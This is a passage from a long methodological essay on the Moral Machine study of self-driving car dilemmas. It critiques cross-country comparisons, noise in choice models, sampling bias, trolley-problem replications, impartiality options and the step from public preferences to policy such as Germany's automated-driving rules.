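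| Mexico | 0.68 | 0.50 | 75% |
| United States | 0.63 | 0.49 | 74% |
| Japan | 0.28 | 0.39 | 70% |
| China | 0.10 | 0.35 | 67% |

The scores suggest that the preference for the young is more than six times as strong in the United States as in China, but the shares differ by seven percentage points.

Ng and Kasneci used the scores as a benchmark for language models. They gave four models dilemmas in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish in which a robot must decide whom to help first, and collected 57,600 decisions. They mainly tested whether a model favors the larger, younger or higher-status side more often for countries where people also favor it more often. This test depends only on the order of the countries, not on the spacing of their scores. Agreement was close to zero (0.086 on a scale from −1 to 1). However, the order of the countries in the human data may itself partly reflect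 small samples or differences in noise.

Z-scores also cause a problem when a researcher clusters countries on several attributes. The effect of inaction ranges from about 0 to 0.09 across countries, and the effect of species from about 0.3 to 0.7. Standardizing gives both the same influence on the clusters, so a difference of 0.02 in inaction counts about as much as a difference of 0.09 in species. The smallest national sample had 101 respondents. If each finished one session, they made 1,313 decisions, and the standard error of their inaction effect is about 0.028, nearly a third of the range across countries. Some of the differences between small countries in the clustering are therefore due to chance.

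A safer procedure is to report unstandardized effects or weights with their intervals, and to estimate those for countries with few respondents using a hierarchical model, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average of all countries. If a plot or clustering needs standardized scores, the unstandardized figures should appear next to them.

### The same preferences with different noise

Even unstandardized effects are hard to compare, because noise in people's answers shrinks both AMCEs and logistic weights. Suppose two countries have identical priorities, but respondents in one of them answer with twice as much noise. Halving the log-odds for each worldwide effect gives:

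| Preference | AMCE | AMCE with twice the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Higher status over lower | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Fit over large | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Female over male | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The respondents in the two columns differ only in how carefully they answered, but a reader could plausibly take the columns as evidence of a culture that respects its elders and cares less about the number of people affected.

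Noise is likely to vary between countries. Effects were larger among respondents who opened the written descriptions, perhaps because people answer with less noise when they understand the pictures better. The website's ten languages did not include Turkish, Indonesian or Vietnamese, so many people had to rely on the icons or read a foreign language. Phones displayed smaller characters, and Awad and colleagues found somewhat different effects on phones and computers. The mix of devices probably also varies by country.

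The published correlations between the nine effects allow a rough test of how much noise matters. If countries differed only in noise, all the effects would be strong in countries where people answered carefully and weak where they answered carelessly. The effects for number and youth do have a correlation of 0.65 across the 130 countries. But the effect for species has a correlation of only 0.11 with number and almost zero with youth, although it varies more between countries than any other effect. The effects for status and inaction are negatively correlated (−0.40). Noise alone can't produce this pattern, so countries must also differ in their priorities.

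Noise is still a serious rival explanation for some of the findings. According to the supplement, individualism goes with stronger preferences for humans (0.47), larger groups (0.50) and the young (0.43). These three effects are the largest worldwide, and they would grow most if respondents in individualistic countries answered with less noise. The rule-of-law findings are harder to explain this way. Stronger rule of law goes with stronger preferences for humans, larger groups and people crossing legally, but with a weaker preference for higher status (−0.30), a preference that less noise would also have strengthened.

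### Ratios and a test of proportional weights

The simplest remedy is to compare ratios of weights, because the noise cancels out of them. The table shows these ratios for Japan, calculated from the log-odds that correspond to its effects.

| | Number | Youth | Number divided by youth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 1.13 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Japan | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

Japan's preference for the larger group is 30 percent weaker than the worldwide figure, but only about 10 percent weaker relative to its preference for the young. Japanese respondents may have smaller weights on both attributes because their answers were noisier or because they care less about them, and no ratio can distinguish these explanations. The ratio supports only the conclusion that they balance number against youth in much the same way as everyone else.

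The same comparison would be a good test of the finding on individualism. If respondents in individualistic countries care more about numbers in particular, the ratio of the number weight to the youth weight should rise with individualism. If the ratio does not change, noise or a general difference in the strength of preferences could explain both correlations.

Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere, who worked on choice models in marketing, published a formal test in 1993. It checks whether two groups have the same weights apart from a common multiplier. For countries A and B and a model with eight weights, the steps are:

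1. Fit the model to each country separately, which takes 16 weights, and add the two log-likelihoods.
2. Fit both countries together with one set of eight weights and one extra number that multiplies all of B's weights, which takes nine parameters.
3. Double the difference between the two log-likelihoods. If the weights really are proportional, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with 16 − 9 = 7 degrees of freedom, so a value above 14.07 rejects proportional weights at the 5 percent level.
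4. If the test does not reject them, fit a model with eight weights and no multiplier. Doubling the loss in log-likelihood tests whether the two countries have the same scale. The threshold is 3.84, with one degree of freedom.

Besides running the test, it is useful to plot one country's weights against the other's. If the weights are proportional, the points lie on a straight line through zero. The countries' priorities may differ on attributes far from that line.

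In the country with 448,125 respondents, even a trivial departure from proportional weights will be statistically significant on this test, so the size of the departure matters more than the p-value. With only 101 respondents, the test will miss large differences. The log-likelihoods also assume independent choices, so repeated answers by the same person require a correction, such as resampling whole respondents. The multiplier represents only noise that affects every attribute alike. If people in one country cannot tell an executive from an ordinary man, only the weight for status shrinks, and the result will look like a difference in priorities.

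### Who answered

All these comparisons describe visitors to a website. About 70 percent of the respondents who filled in the optional survey were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Differences between countries could therefore reflect differences in who visited the site. Visitors may be fairly ordinary people in a country where internet access is nearly universal, but where access is rare, they are probably richer, more urban and more likely to know English than the rest of the population.

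Awad and colleagues tested the effect of reweighting for one country, the United States. They sorted respondents into 300 cells by age, sex, income and education, and weighted each cell to match census data. Twenty cells had no respondents, but these covered less than 4 percent of the population. The effects kept their direction and order, except for the small preference for pedestrians over passengers.

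This is reassuring about age, sex, income and education among Americans, but the samples from the other 129 countries may be skewed in other ways. The same reweighting would not work in a country with 101 respondents, because they could not fill 300 cells. Reweighting also assumes that young women who visited the website resemble those who did not, which the researchers call a strong assumption.

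Their main defense is that visitors to the site are a population of interest because they follow technology, have probably thought about self-driving cars and are likely to be among the first to buy one. This is a reasonable argument for a manufacturer who wants to know what customers will accept. It is much weaker for a regulator, because self-driving cars will also affect people who have never visited such a site, including elderly pedestrians.

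They also argue that random samples are not feasible for nine attributes in over a hundred countries, and that the results would be unlikely to match known cultural groups and economic indicators if the samples were worthless. The match shows that the data are more than random clicks, but a biased sample can also produce it, since internet access and education follow regional and economic lines.

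The worldwide averages also depend on how countries are weighted. The published averages count every decision equally, so they lean towards countries with many visitors, such as the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France. Weighting all countries equally would give Luxembourg as much influence as India, and weighting by population would give most influence to a few large countries. Awad and colleagues consider each option justifiable but open to criticism. Anyone who compares a country with "the world average" should say which weighting they used.

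### Whether the dilemmas mean the same everywhere

A country's weight for an attribute describes a moral priority only if people there see the same thing in the picture as people elsewhere. Two bilingual speakers translated the descriptions into each language and back, which reduces wording errors. Language explains little of how countries cluster. When the team repeated the clustering using only answers from people who had not opened a description, the clusters barely changed, except for some countries with French connections. Spain is also in a different cluster from most of Spanish-speaking Latin America.

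The same picture may mean different things in different countries, which these checks do not rule out. The main effect for status compares executives with homeless people. A respondent may see the executive as a wealthy person, someone whose work supports many others, or someone who got rich in a corrupt system. A homeless person may suggest misfortune in one country and addiction in another. Respondents may also differ in whether they see a dog as a member of the family or a stray.

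The weight on crossing signals is particularly hard to compare across countries. Crossing on red may look reckless where almost everyone obeys signals, but normal and blameless where drivers and pedestrians routinely ignore them. Two respondents could therefore agree that reckless people deserve less protection and still give a red light different weights. The weight's correlation with the rule of law could reflect these different beliefs about what crossing on red indicates, even if people value obeying the law equally.

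Researchers have several ways to investigate this:

- They can ask a sample in each country to describe the characters and to rate how much each pedestrian is to blame.
- They can fit a separate value for every character type in each country. If executives and doctors both gain value relative to an ordinary man, a general preference for status is plausible. If only executives do, the word or the icon probably has a local meaning.
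- They can replace the symbols with explicit facts, for example that the pedestrian saw the red light and that hardly anyone crosses on red at this junction.

### Differences within a country

A national average is of little use for predicting an individual's choices. In the figures above, respondents saved the younger group in 66 percent of age dilemmas in the country with the weakest preference for the young, and in 79 percent in the ranked country with the strongest. Even if the choices were split evenly between these two countries, knowing the country would account for only about 2 percent of the variance in single choices. Most of the rest comes from other features of the dilemma, differences between people and noise, which these averages cannot separate.

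In a subgroup of 492,921 respondents who completed the survey, Awad and colleagues used age, education, sex, income, politics and religion to predict whether a respondent chose the generally preferred option. They describe the effects as small, with all coefficients below 0.1. None of the six characteristics divided respondents into groups with opposite preferences. For example, both men and women favored female characters, though women did so more strongly.

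The threshold of 0.1 is fairly high, because a change of 0.1 in the probability of saving the younger group would change the AMCE by 0.2, and the full gap between the ranked countries is only about 0.27. The analysis also pools respondents from all countries, so it cannot show whether religion, for example, divides people more in one country than in another. A model with separate weights for people nested within countries could show this, and would be a better basis for a policy than treating each country as a single voter.

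### Other experiments across countries

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) compared countries on the trolley problem in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. They collected 70,000 responses through a separate part of the Moral Machine website, with at least 200 people per country. Each visitor judged three cases. In Switch, a man can divert a runaway vehicle from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and the one person's body stops the vehicle. In Footbridge, the man has to push a large person in front of the vehicle to save the five.

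On average across countries, 81 percent of respondents endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72 percent in Loop and 51 percent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. Differences in noise cannot easily explain this pattern, because noise pulls every share towards 50 percent without reversing their order.

The researchers also plotted each country's differences between cases against its sample size. Chance differences between countries should shrink as samples grow. In countries with large samples, the gap between Switch and Loop converged on a similar value, but the gap between Loop and Footbridge did not, which suggests that countries really differ on whether pushing someone is worse. The same method would suit the Moral Machine's country effects.

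Overall willingness to sacrifice was higher in the United States than in China or Japan. But the United States was among the most willing Western countries, and China and Japan were among the least willing Eastern ones, so earlier studies that compared only these countries may have exaggerated the difference between East and West.

The clearest correlate was relational mobility, a measure of how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Across 23 countries, it correlated with endorsing the sacrifice at 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge. One proposed reason is that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy, which does them more harm where friends are hard to replace. Extra noise in countries with low mobility could lower the 81 percent for Switch but would hardly move the 51 percent for Footbridge, so the Footbridge correlation is evidence against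 noise as the explanation. However, the pattern depends heavily on a few Asian countries, only six judging by the reported statistics. In a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said it was too early to draw a clear causal link.

This study shares the main weakness of the Moral Machine, because its respondents were volunteers on the same website. Of those who filled in the survey, 75 percent were men, 75 percent were under 32 and 73 percent were college-educated. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs, Protzko and colleagues, 2022) is a valuable check because its participants were recruited separately. It repeated a well-known American experiment with 27,502 participants in 45 countries. The experiment varied whether the sacrifice required physical force and whether the victim's death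 was the means of saving the others or a side effect.

Bago and colleagues found that physical force made sacrificing someone less acceptable in the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. In the original American study, force had mattered more when the victim's death was the means of saving others. Bago and colleagues replicated this result in the United States and the Western group, but the evidence from the Eastern and Southern groups was inconclusive and depended on which participants they excluded. They found no strong association between individualism and people's judgments.

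That last result is compatible with the Moral Machine's correlation between individualism and saving more lives, because the two experiments measure different things. Saving the greater number in a trolley case always means killing someone who would otherwise live, while in the Moral Machine it means this only when the larger group is in the car's path. But the result is a reason not to read the correlation as evidence that individualistic cultures are generally more willing to sacrifice one person for many.

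*Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) agrees that the order of the cases appears to be universal while the level of acceptance varies. It objects that Awad and colleagues offered no direct evidence for their suggestion that a universal order points to basic cognitive processes. A shared norm against pushing people to their deaths could also explain the order.

Studies outside the usual online samples do not support a simple contrast between the West and everyone else. *Small-scale utilitarianism* (2021) reports high acceptance of sacrificing one person to save five among a farming population in Nicaragua. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review, describes a study in which indigenous people from a remote valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to choose the greater good.

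The review also describes a study that used the CNI model to compare American and Japanese online workers. A low rate of sacrifice in one country could come from less concern for consequences, stronger norms or a general preference for inaction. The model suits comparisons between countries because it estimates these three separately.

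## From stated choices to moral values

A weight for age or social status, whether it comes from one country or from all of them, summarizes clicks on drawings of accidents that never happened. Turning such weights into a rule for real cars takes an argument with four steps:

1. People prefer the outcomes they clicked on.
2. They would make the same choices if the accidents were real.
3. Their choices express considered moral judgments.
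4. Those judgments should guide policy.

A respondent who saves an executive and lets a homeless man die may have had no preference and clicked only because the website required an answer. If the respondent did have a preference, it might disappear in a real emergency, or they might be ashamed of it on reflection. Even a preference they would act on in an emergency and endorse on reflection may be one that no government should write into law.

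### Adding an option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the Moral Machine found preferences for unequal treatment because it gave people no way to ask for equal treatment. They recruited roughly representative samples of Americans and Britons and kept 2,352 people after attention checks. Of these, 1,129 answered questions with two options, such as whether self-driving cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other 1,223 had a third option, to treat the lives of both groups equally.

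When participants had two options, 87.7 percent chose to save women, but when they had three, 97.9 percent chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more lives or fewer.

In a follow-up with 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Large majorities again chose it for sex (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and status (84.7 percent), but 53.1 percent wanted cars to spare people who obey the law over people who break it. Bigman and Gray also asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives and whether the car has to act, while the other also considered age, sex and status. The car that ignored personal features got 89.9 percent of the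 votes.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the Moral Machine team objected that the word "kill" appears in the first two options of the main study but not in the third (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020). Equal treatment could be described just as accurately by saying that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". In the follow-up, which used more neutral wording, the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions. The two studies used different survey panels, so wording may not explain the whole drop.

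Awad and colleagues add that Moral Machine visitors could have ignored age, because every dilemma also differed in some other way. If millions had done so, the effect of age (its AMCE) would have been close to zero. This is a fair point, and it allows a rough check on whether people who want equal treatment chose accordingly. Suppose that everyone who wants cars to ignore an attribute also ignored it in the Moral Machine, and that everyone else always favored the same side. The attribute's AMCE would then equal the share of people who do not want cars to ignore it. Real effects should be smaller than this maximum.

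| Attribute | Want cars to ignore it (follow-up wording) | Largest AMCE the others could produce | Published AMCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 92.6% | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Fitness | 88.8% | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Status | 84.7% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Age | 61.1% | 0.39 | 0.49 |

All four published effects are above the maximum. Some of the excess may be because the Moral Machine's visitors, who were mostly young and male, differ from an American survey panel. Unless this difference explains the excess, many people must have let these attributes influence their clicks even though they would tell a car to ignore them.

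The Moral Machine itself collected some evidence on this. After 13 dilemmas, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one per attribute, and set how much each should matter. The midpoint meant that the attribute should not matter. According to Awad and colleagues, 585,531 people moved at least one slider. Their settings clearly favored humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For sex, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and inaction, the most common setting was the midpoint. These settings match the order of the published effects except for status, where people's choices had favored executives but the most common slider setting was the midpoint.

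Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's 13 choices, which makes the agreement between choices and sliders less impressive. A visitor who wanted equality but moved the age slider only part of the way there would still count as favoring the young. The result for status is harder to dismiss because the starting positions biased the answers against it.

### Impartiality needs a rule

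Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that people who choose "equal treatment" mostly want impartiality as the philosopher Bernard Gert defined it. A choice is impartial with respect to some consideration if that consideration has no influence on it. When a car must hit either a man or a woman, impartiality about gender doesn't determine which one it should hit, because several rules are compatible with it. The car could stay on course, choose at random or alternate between hitting men and women. Random choice gives both people the same chance of survival, while staying on course always kills the person in the way.

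Paulo and colleagues gave 102 people dilemmas in which they could choose between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, or a man and a woman. Each dilemma came in three versions, with a different impartial rule as the third option. Participants chose the impartial option 76 percent of the time when it was inaction, 67 percent when it was random choice and 61 percent when it was alternation. Inaction may have been the most popular partly because some people dislike intervening, whatever they think about impartiality.

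The differences between attributes were larger. For sex, participants chose the impartial option 97.9 percent of the time when it was worded as "treat equally", 92.6 percent when it was worded as "without considering personal features" and 89.5 percent when it was a specific rule. For age, the figures were 77.3, 61.1 and 41.2 percent. The dependence on the rule is even clearer in Paulo and colleagues' statistical model, a logistic regression with a separate intercept for each person. Its coefficients imply that a participant with an average intercept would choose the impartial option for age 56 percent of the time if it meant staying on course, 32 percent if it meant a random choice and 20 percent if it meant alternating. These figures assume that changing the rule has the same effect on the log-odds in all three dilemmas.

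So the objection to forced choice succeeds for sex and largely succeeds for status, but it is inconclusive for age, because many people who like the idea of ignoring age change their minds when they see what the car would do instead.

Adding a third option can also change people's answers, because they would rather escape the dilemma. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 307 dilemmas from film plots and situations that AI systems might face, and added two options to each, a compromise between the original options and a proposal that changed the terms of the conflict. The group chose one of the new options in 60.4 percent of the dilemmas where people had written them, and in 62.2 percent of those where a language model had.

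That is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the four options were new, so people choosing at random would have picked a new one 50 percent of the time. Only 31 people took part across the two-option and four-option experiments, and five judged each dilemma. The two experiments used separate groups, so they can't show whether anyone changed their mind. The dilemmas also did not involve cars. People can often find a compromise in everyday conflicts, but there is none when a car's brakes have failed and both lanes are occupied, and few people chose the added options in dilemmas about safety. The study gives more reason to ask how often such accidents have exactly two possible outcomes than to add a compromise to the Moral Machine.

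### Choices with real victims

Researchers cannot stage fatal accidents, so they use smaller harms to test whether hypothetical answers match behavior. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) first had students at Ghent University judge ten hypothetical dilemmas. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time and saw two cages connected to a shock machine, one with five mice and the other with a single mouse. An experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

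In the hypothetical group, 34 percent said they would leave the button alone, but only 16 percent of students in the real situation did so. Answers to the ten dilemmas predicted what the hypothetical group said about the mice. Each unit on the scale multiplied the odds of saying they would press the button by 2.14. For students who faced real mice, the factor was 1.35 and could easily have been due to chance. Their earlier answers did predict how much they doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

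The data are too thin to show that hypothetical dilemmas do not predict behavior, although many readers drew that conclusion. The test statistics in the paper imply that the logarithms of the two factors, 0.76 and 0.30, have standard errors of about 0.35 and 0.36. The difference of 0.46 therefore has a standard error of 0.50 and could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent interval for real mice runs from about 0.66 to 2.74, so the true factor could even be larger than the one for imagined mice. Two critics, Evans and Brandt, tested the difference directly and found that it was not significant. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept this and agree that the study was too small for the comparison, but they still think the evidence leans towards a weaker link with real behavior. The students were also, on average, 55 percent sure that no shock would come, so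 the situation was not entirely real to them.

In later experiments, reported in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive painful electric shocks or to shock a third person instead. Their answers to traditional dilemmas predicted these decisions moderately well. The sex of the potential victims did not significantly affect the decisions. This is a reason to be cautious about the small preference for saving women in the Moral Machine data, though choosing who gets a brief shock is very different from choosing who dies.

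In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) replaced the people on the trolley tracks with other participants' bonus payments of one dollar each. The 301 participants had answered hypothetical trolley questions four to five years earlier, and those answers were statistically significant predictors of what they did with the money. The hypothetical answers therefore reflect something that lasts for years and carries over to choices with small but real consequences.

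Predicting how many people will act is a separate problem from predicting which people will, and the evidence on how many is mixed. Students facing real mice were more willing to sacrifice one to save five than students who only imagined the mice. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, reported the opposite in experiments where the harm was children losing meals. Bostyn and Roets reply that the children would not have received those meals without the experiment, so taking one away is not like causing pain. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, found people more willing to harm others for profit in a real situation than in a hypothetical one.

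This suggests trusting a fitted model's ranking of people or groups more than its predicted percentages. The constant terms, such as the intervention weight, are especially likely to change when the consequences are real.

It isn't clear, though, which real behavior Moral Machine answers should predict. Visitors to the website will never have to choose which group a car spares, because engineers make that decision months or years in advance. The public decides whether to buy a self-driving car, ride in one or protest after an accident. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) found that people approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more lives and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protect passengers. A respondent can therefore sincerely choose to sacrifice the passengers and still refuse to buy a car that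 would do so.

### Four seconds or one

Virtual reality makes the situation vivid without harming anyone. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car. Obstacles emerged from fog in both lanes, or sometimes in only one, and the driver could change lanes until about 15 meters before the collision. The 17 kinds of obstacle included objects, animals, people and groups. Each person drove nine trials with four seconds to decide and nine with one second.

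The researchers pooled everyone's choices and fitted a logistic regression much like the character coding from earlier sections:

log-odds of taking the left lane = v(right) − v(left) + w · s + b.

Here v is the value of the obstacle in each lane, s records the lane in which the car started, w measures the effect of the starting lane, and b is a general preference for the left lane. When participants had four seconds to choose, the model correctly predicted 91.6 percent of held-out choices. Many pairs were easy, such as a person against an object, so this figure can't be compared with the roughly 76 percent for the Moral Machine. The value was 2.76 for a boy and 2.12 for a man, so the model predicts a 65 percent chance of saving the boy over the man.

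A simpler model gave everything in a category the same value (the categories were empty lanes, objects, animals, humans and groups). It was 91.2 percent accurate with seven parameters instead of 20. Differences between potential human victims, which produce most of the controversial weights in the Moral Machine, therefore added almost nothing to the prediction. The experiment was too small to show that drivers ignore such differences. For example, drivers had to choose between a man and a woman in only five of the slower trials.

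With one second to decide, accuracy fell to 80.8 percent and the range of the fitted values shrank by half. Noise from mistakes is a good explanation for the smaller values, and Sütfeld and colleagues favor it too. They could count obvious mistakes in trials where one lane was empty, because nobody has a reason to hit an obstacle when the other lane is clear. Drivers did this in 2.8 percent of such trials with four seconds and in 12.0 percent with one. The rise of about 9 points is close to the 11-point loss of accuracy. The smaller values could also mean that hurried drivers care less about the difference between a person and a dog. The researchers' formal test cannot distinguish noise from such a change in priorities, because it compared one shared set of weights with two entirely separate sets (p = 0.037) and did not include the intermediate possibility that all the weights shrink by the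 same factor.

The slower drivers were also somewhat reluctant to change lanes. The reported coefficient of 0.47 implies that they would stay in their lane about 62 percent of the time if two obstacles had equal values. The signs printed in the paper would make this a preference for changing lanes, so anyone reusing the coefficient would need to check the original code.

Sütfeld and colleagues argue that models for self-driving cars should match the decisions people make in the same context. But a driver with one second to react is probably not in the same context as a car. The driver's mistakes come from having too little time, and software that copied them would give up one of its advantages. The researchers themselves cite the inconsistency of hurried choices as a reason to let software decide.

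Presentation can greatly change people's choices even when the dilemma stays the same. The paper describes an experiment by Francis and colleagues in which about 10 percent of people who read the Footbridge case said they would push the stranger, while up to 70 percent of those in virtual reality did. However, another virtual-reality study, of the case in which a trolley can be diverted, found the same 90 percent approval as text versions. Format evidently affects choices much more in some dilemmas than in others, and no one has made this comparison for each attribute in the Moral Machine's cartoons.

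### People who change their answers

A choice expresses a settled value only if the person would make it again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get a kidney and repeated the questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial questions, participants changed their answers around 10 to 18 percent of the time on average, though individuals differed widely. They changed their answers more often on questions they found difficult or took longer to answer.

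This fits the random utility model, which predicts that choices between options of nearly equal value will be the least stable. It also means that a person's answers in a 13-question session might differ on another day. Random changes mostly cancel out in a country's average, but they make an individual's fitted profile much less reliable.

Other changes have a reason. Participants in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* faced the electric-shock decision twice, and about a third switched, mainly to spread the pain more evenly. Someone who shocks the single person in the first round and the pair in the second may be following one consistent principle of fairness. A logistic regression that treats the rounds as separate choices would count the switch as noise. The correction for inconsistent answers described earlier would do worse, because it would take a switching rate of one third to mean that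 people report the wrong preference 21 percent of the time, and would enlarge the estimated preference to compensate.

The Moral Machine cannot detect whether people care about fairness across accidents, because each dilemma has new victims and no history. A manufacturer with thousands of cars would apply the same rule in many accidents. If that rule always favors the same kind of person, the others bear the risk every time, and people who accept the choice in one case may object to the pattern.

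### Harm that is only likely

Moral Machine dilemmas involve only certain deaths, while real cars mostly choose between risks. The simplest way to extend a fitted model is to multiply each value by the probability of death. In one of the models by Agrawal and colleagues, a man had a value of 0.692 and a dog 0.152. A car following this rule would accept a risk p of killing the man in order to avoid certainly killing the dog as long as

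p · 0.692 < 0.152,

which allows any risk up to 22 percent. Hardly anyone would want a car to take a one-in-five chance of killing a person for the sake of a dog.

The calculation fails because the data support neither of its assumptions. Respondents never saw a probability, so the data don't show that a 20 percent chance of death counts one fifth as much as certain death. The ratio of the two values also depends on where zero lies, which only a small part of the data can determine. A new experiment would have to vary the probabilities.

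Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,638 participants for *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (2019). A car could stay in its lane or swerve, and either maneuver might hit someone. Participants' judgments varied considerably with the probabilities when these were known, and less when they were unknown. Many participants treated staying in the lane and braking as the reasonable default, even when it did not minimize expected harm. After an accident had happened, they also judged that default less harshly than swerving. The small preference for inaction in the Moral Machine may therefore understate how much people want a car to stay in its lane when the outcome of a swerve is unknown.

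Judgments can also change with experience. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* adapted 13 dilemmas from real events, such as whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders. Each action had possible good and bad outcomes, so participants could not be sure what their choice would lead to. In some dilemmas a moral rule opposed the action while cost–benefit reasoning supported it, and in others this was reversed. As the title indicates, how much people relied on rules or on cost–benefit reasoning depended on what they had learned from outcomes. Visitors to the Moral Machine always knew the outcome in advance, so they could not learn from outcomes in this way.

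### Preference, judgment and prejudice

Three respondents could save the executive over the homeless man for different reasons, and their choices would look identical in the data. One believes that more people depend on the executive and has thought about whether that should count. Another finds the figure in the suit more appealing and has no view on whether that matters morally. The third despises homeless people.

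Fitting the model to people's choices cannot separate considered judgment from prejudice. The worldwide effect of status corresponds to log-odds of about 0.73. All of that might come from judgment, or 0.10 might come from judgment and 0.63 from prejudice. Judgment might even favor the homeless man (−0.20) and be outweighed by prejudice (0.93). Any split that adds up to 0.73 gives the same predictions. A good fit is not evidence that the weight reflects judgment, because a model of prejudiced choices has to include the effect of prejudice to be accurate.

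Bigman and Gray argue that if the Moral Machine had forced people to choose between Black and white pedestrians, the results might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. Before collecting any responses, the Moral Machine researchers had already made a moral decision by leaving out race but including sex, age, fitness and status.

Some evidence can partly separate a judgment from a prejudice. A person should still hold a judgment after having time to reflect, seeing the general rule it implies and having to give a reason for it. The sliders are a modest test of this. Awad and colleagues conclude that people's choices about status may reveal an implicit bias, and that the same people would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it. On number and species, people's choices agree with their explicit statements, which makes it more plausible that those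 weights reflect something people endorse.

People can endorse a prejudice after reflection or deny one to make a good impression. Their answers about a general rule are not necessarily more genuine than their answers about a case. Someone who supports equal treatment in the abstract may discover, on seeing a picture of a child, that age matters to them. Awad and colleagues leave open whether the two methods measure one stable set of preferences or draw out different parts of views that people have not yet made consistent. Kagan's argument about factors that don't add up implies that even a considered judgment about one pair of cases may not hold for the next.

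### From public opinion to a rule for cars

The philosopher John Harris rejects the whole project in *The Immoral Machine* (2020). He reconstructs its argument as moving from what the public prefers to a claim of public acceptance, then to a moral license, and finally to permission to program cars that spare some people and condemn others. Harris thinks each step fails. A survey can show that many people would accept a particular death, but their acceptance gives nobody the right to cause it.

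In *Why the Moral Machine Is a Monster* (2019), Abby Everett Jaques objects that the experiment asks the wrong kind of question. Participants judge what should happen in one accident, but programming a car sets a policy for every accident of that kind, and a policy has effects that no single case has. For example, if cars were known to spare the fit over the large, large people would be less safe on every street, and their lives would officially count for less under the law.

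Turning a fitted model into a policy makes this worse. In dilemmas between men and women, about 56 percent of choices favored women. A car that always follows the higher fitted value would save the woman whenever nothing else differs, even though most respondents may have contributed nothing to that slight lean.

In June 2017, before the Moral Machine results appeared, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister published 20 rules for automated driving. The ninth prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although it says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Another rule puts human life above the lives of animals. A 2021 German law on driverless vehicles adopted the central idea, prohibiting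 systems from weighing human lives by personal characteristics.

In their 2018 paper, Awad and colleagues found that these rules matched respondents' preferences on humans and animals but conflicted with them on age. They also noted that the commission had left room for saving the greater number. They did not recommend that governments allow cars to favor children, let alone women, athletes or executives. But they warned that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. In their later reply, they likewise described the aim as helping policymakers by showing them what citizens prefer.

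Harris's objection barely weakens that modest position, because knowing what the public thinks does not justify acting on it. The harder problem is whether the Moral Machine provides the right information. A government that wants to anticipate anger about a rule should ask people about the rule, including the reasons for it and the alternatives. When researchers asked about age in roughly this way, between 41 and 77 percent chose the impartial answer, depending on the wording. Those figures are consistent with a backlash, but also with fairly broad acceptance.

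In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) propose treating public opinion as one input, to be weighed against ethical theories and principles and revised where it conflicts with them. On that approach, a large preference weight is a reason to look for the moral consideration behind it. A defensible consideration, such as the years of life a child stands to lose, can enter the debate on its merits, but without one the size of the weight is not an argument for the preference.

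A developer who wants to respect the German rule must also choose how to remove age, sex, fitness and status from the model. Deleting them from the inputs and refitting can shift part of their effect onto the remaining weights. In the Moral Machine, larger groups tend to have higher total status scores, so the weight for number would include some of the preference for status. Fitting the full model first and then setting the prohibited weights to zero avoids this, provided that the data could separate the attributes. The developer still has to justify the remaining weights, because the rule prohibits certain attributes without making every other one acceptable.

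### Language models and the average human

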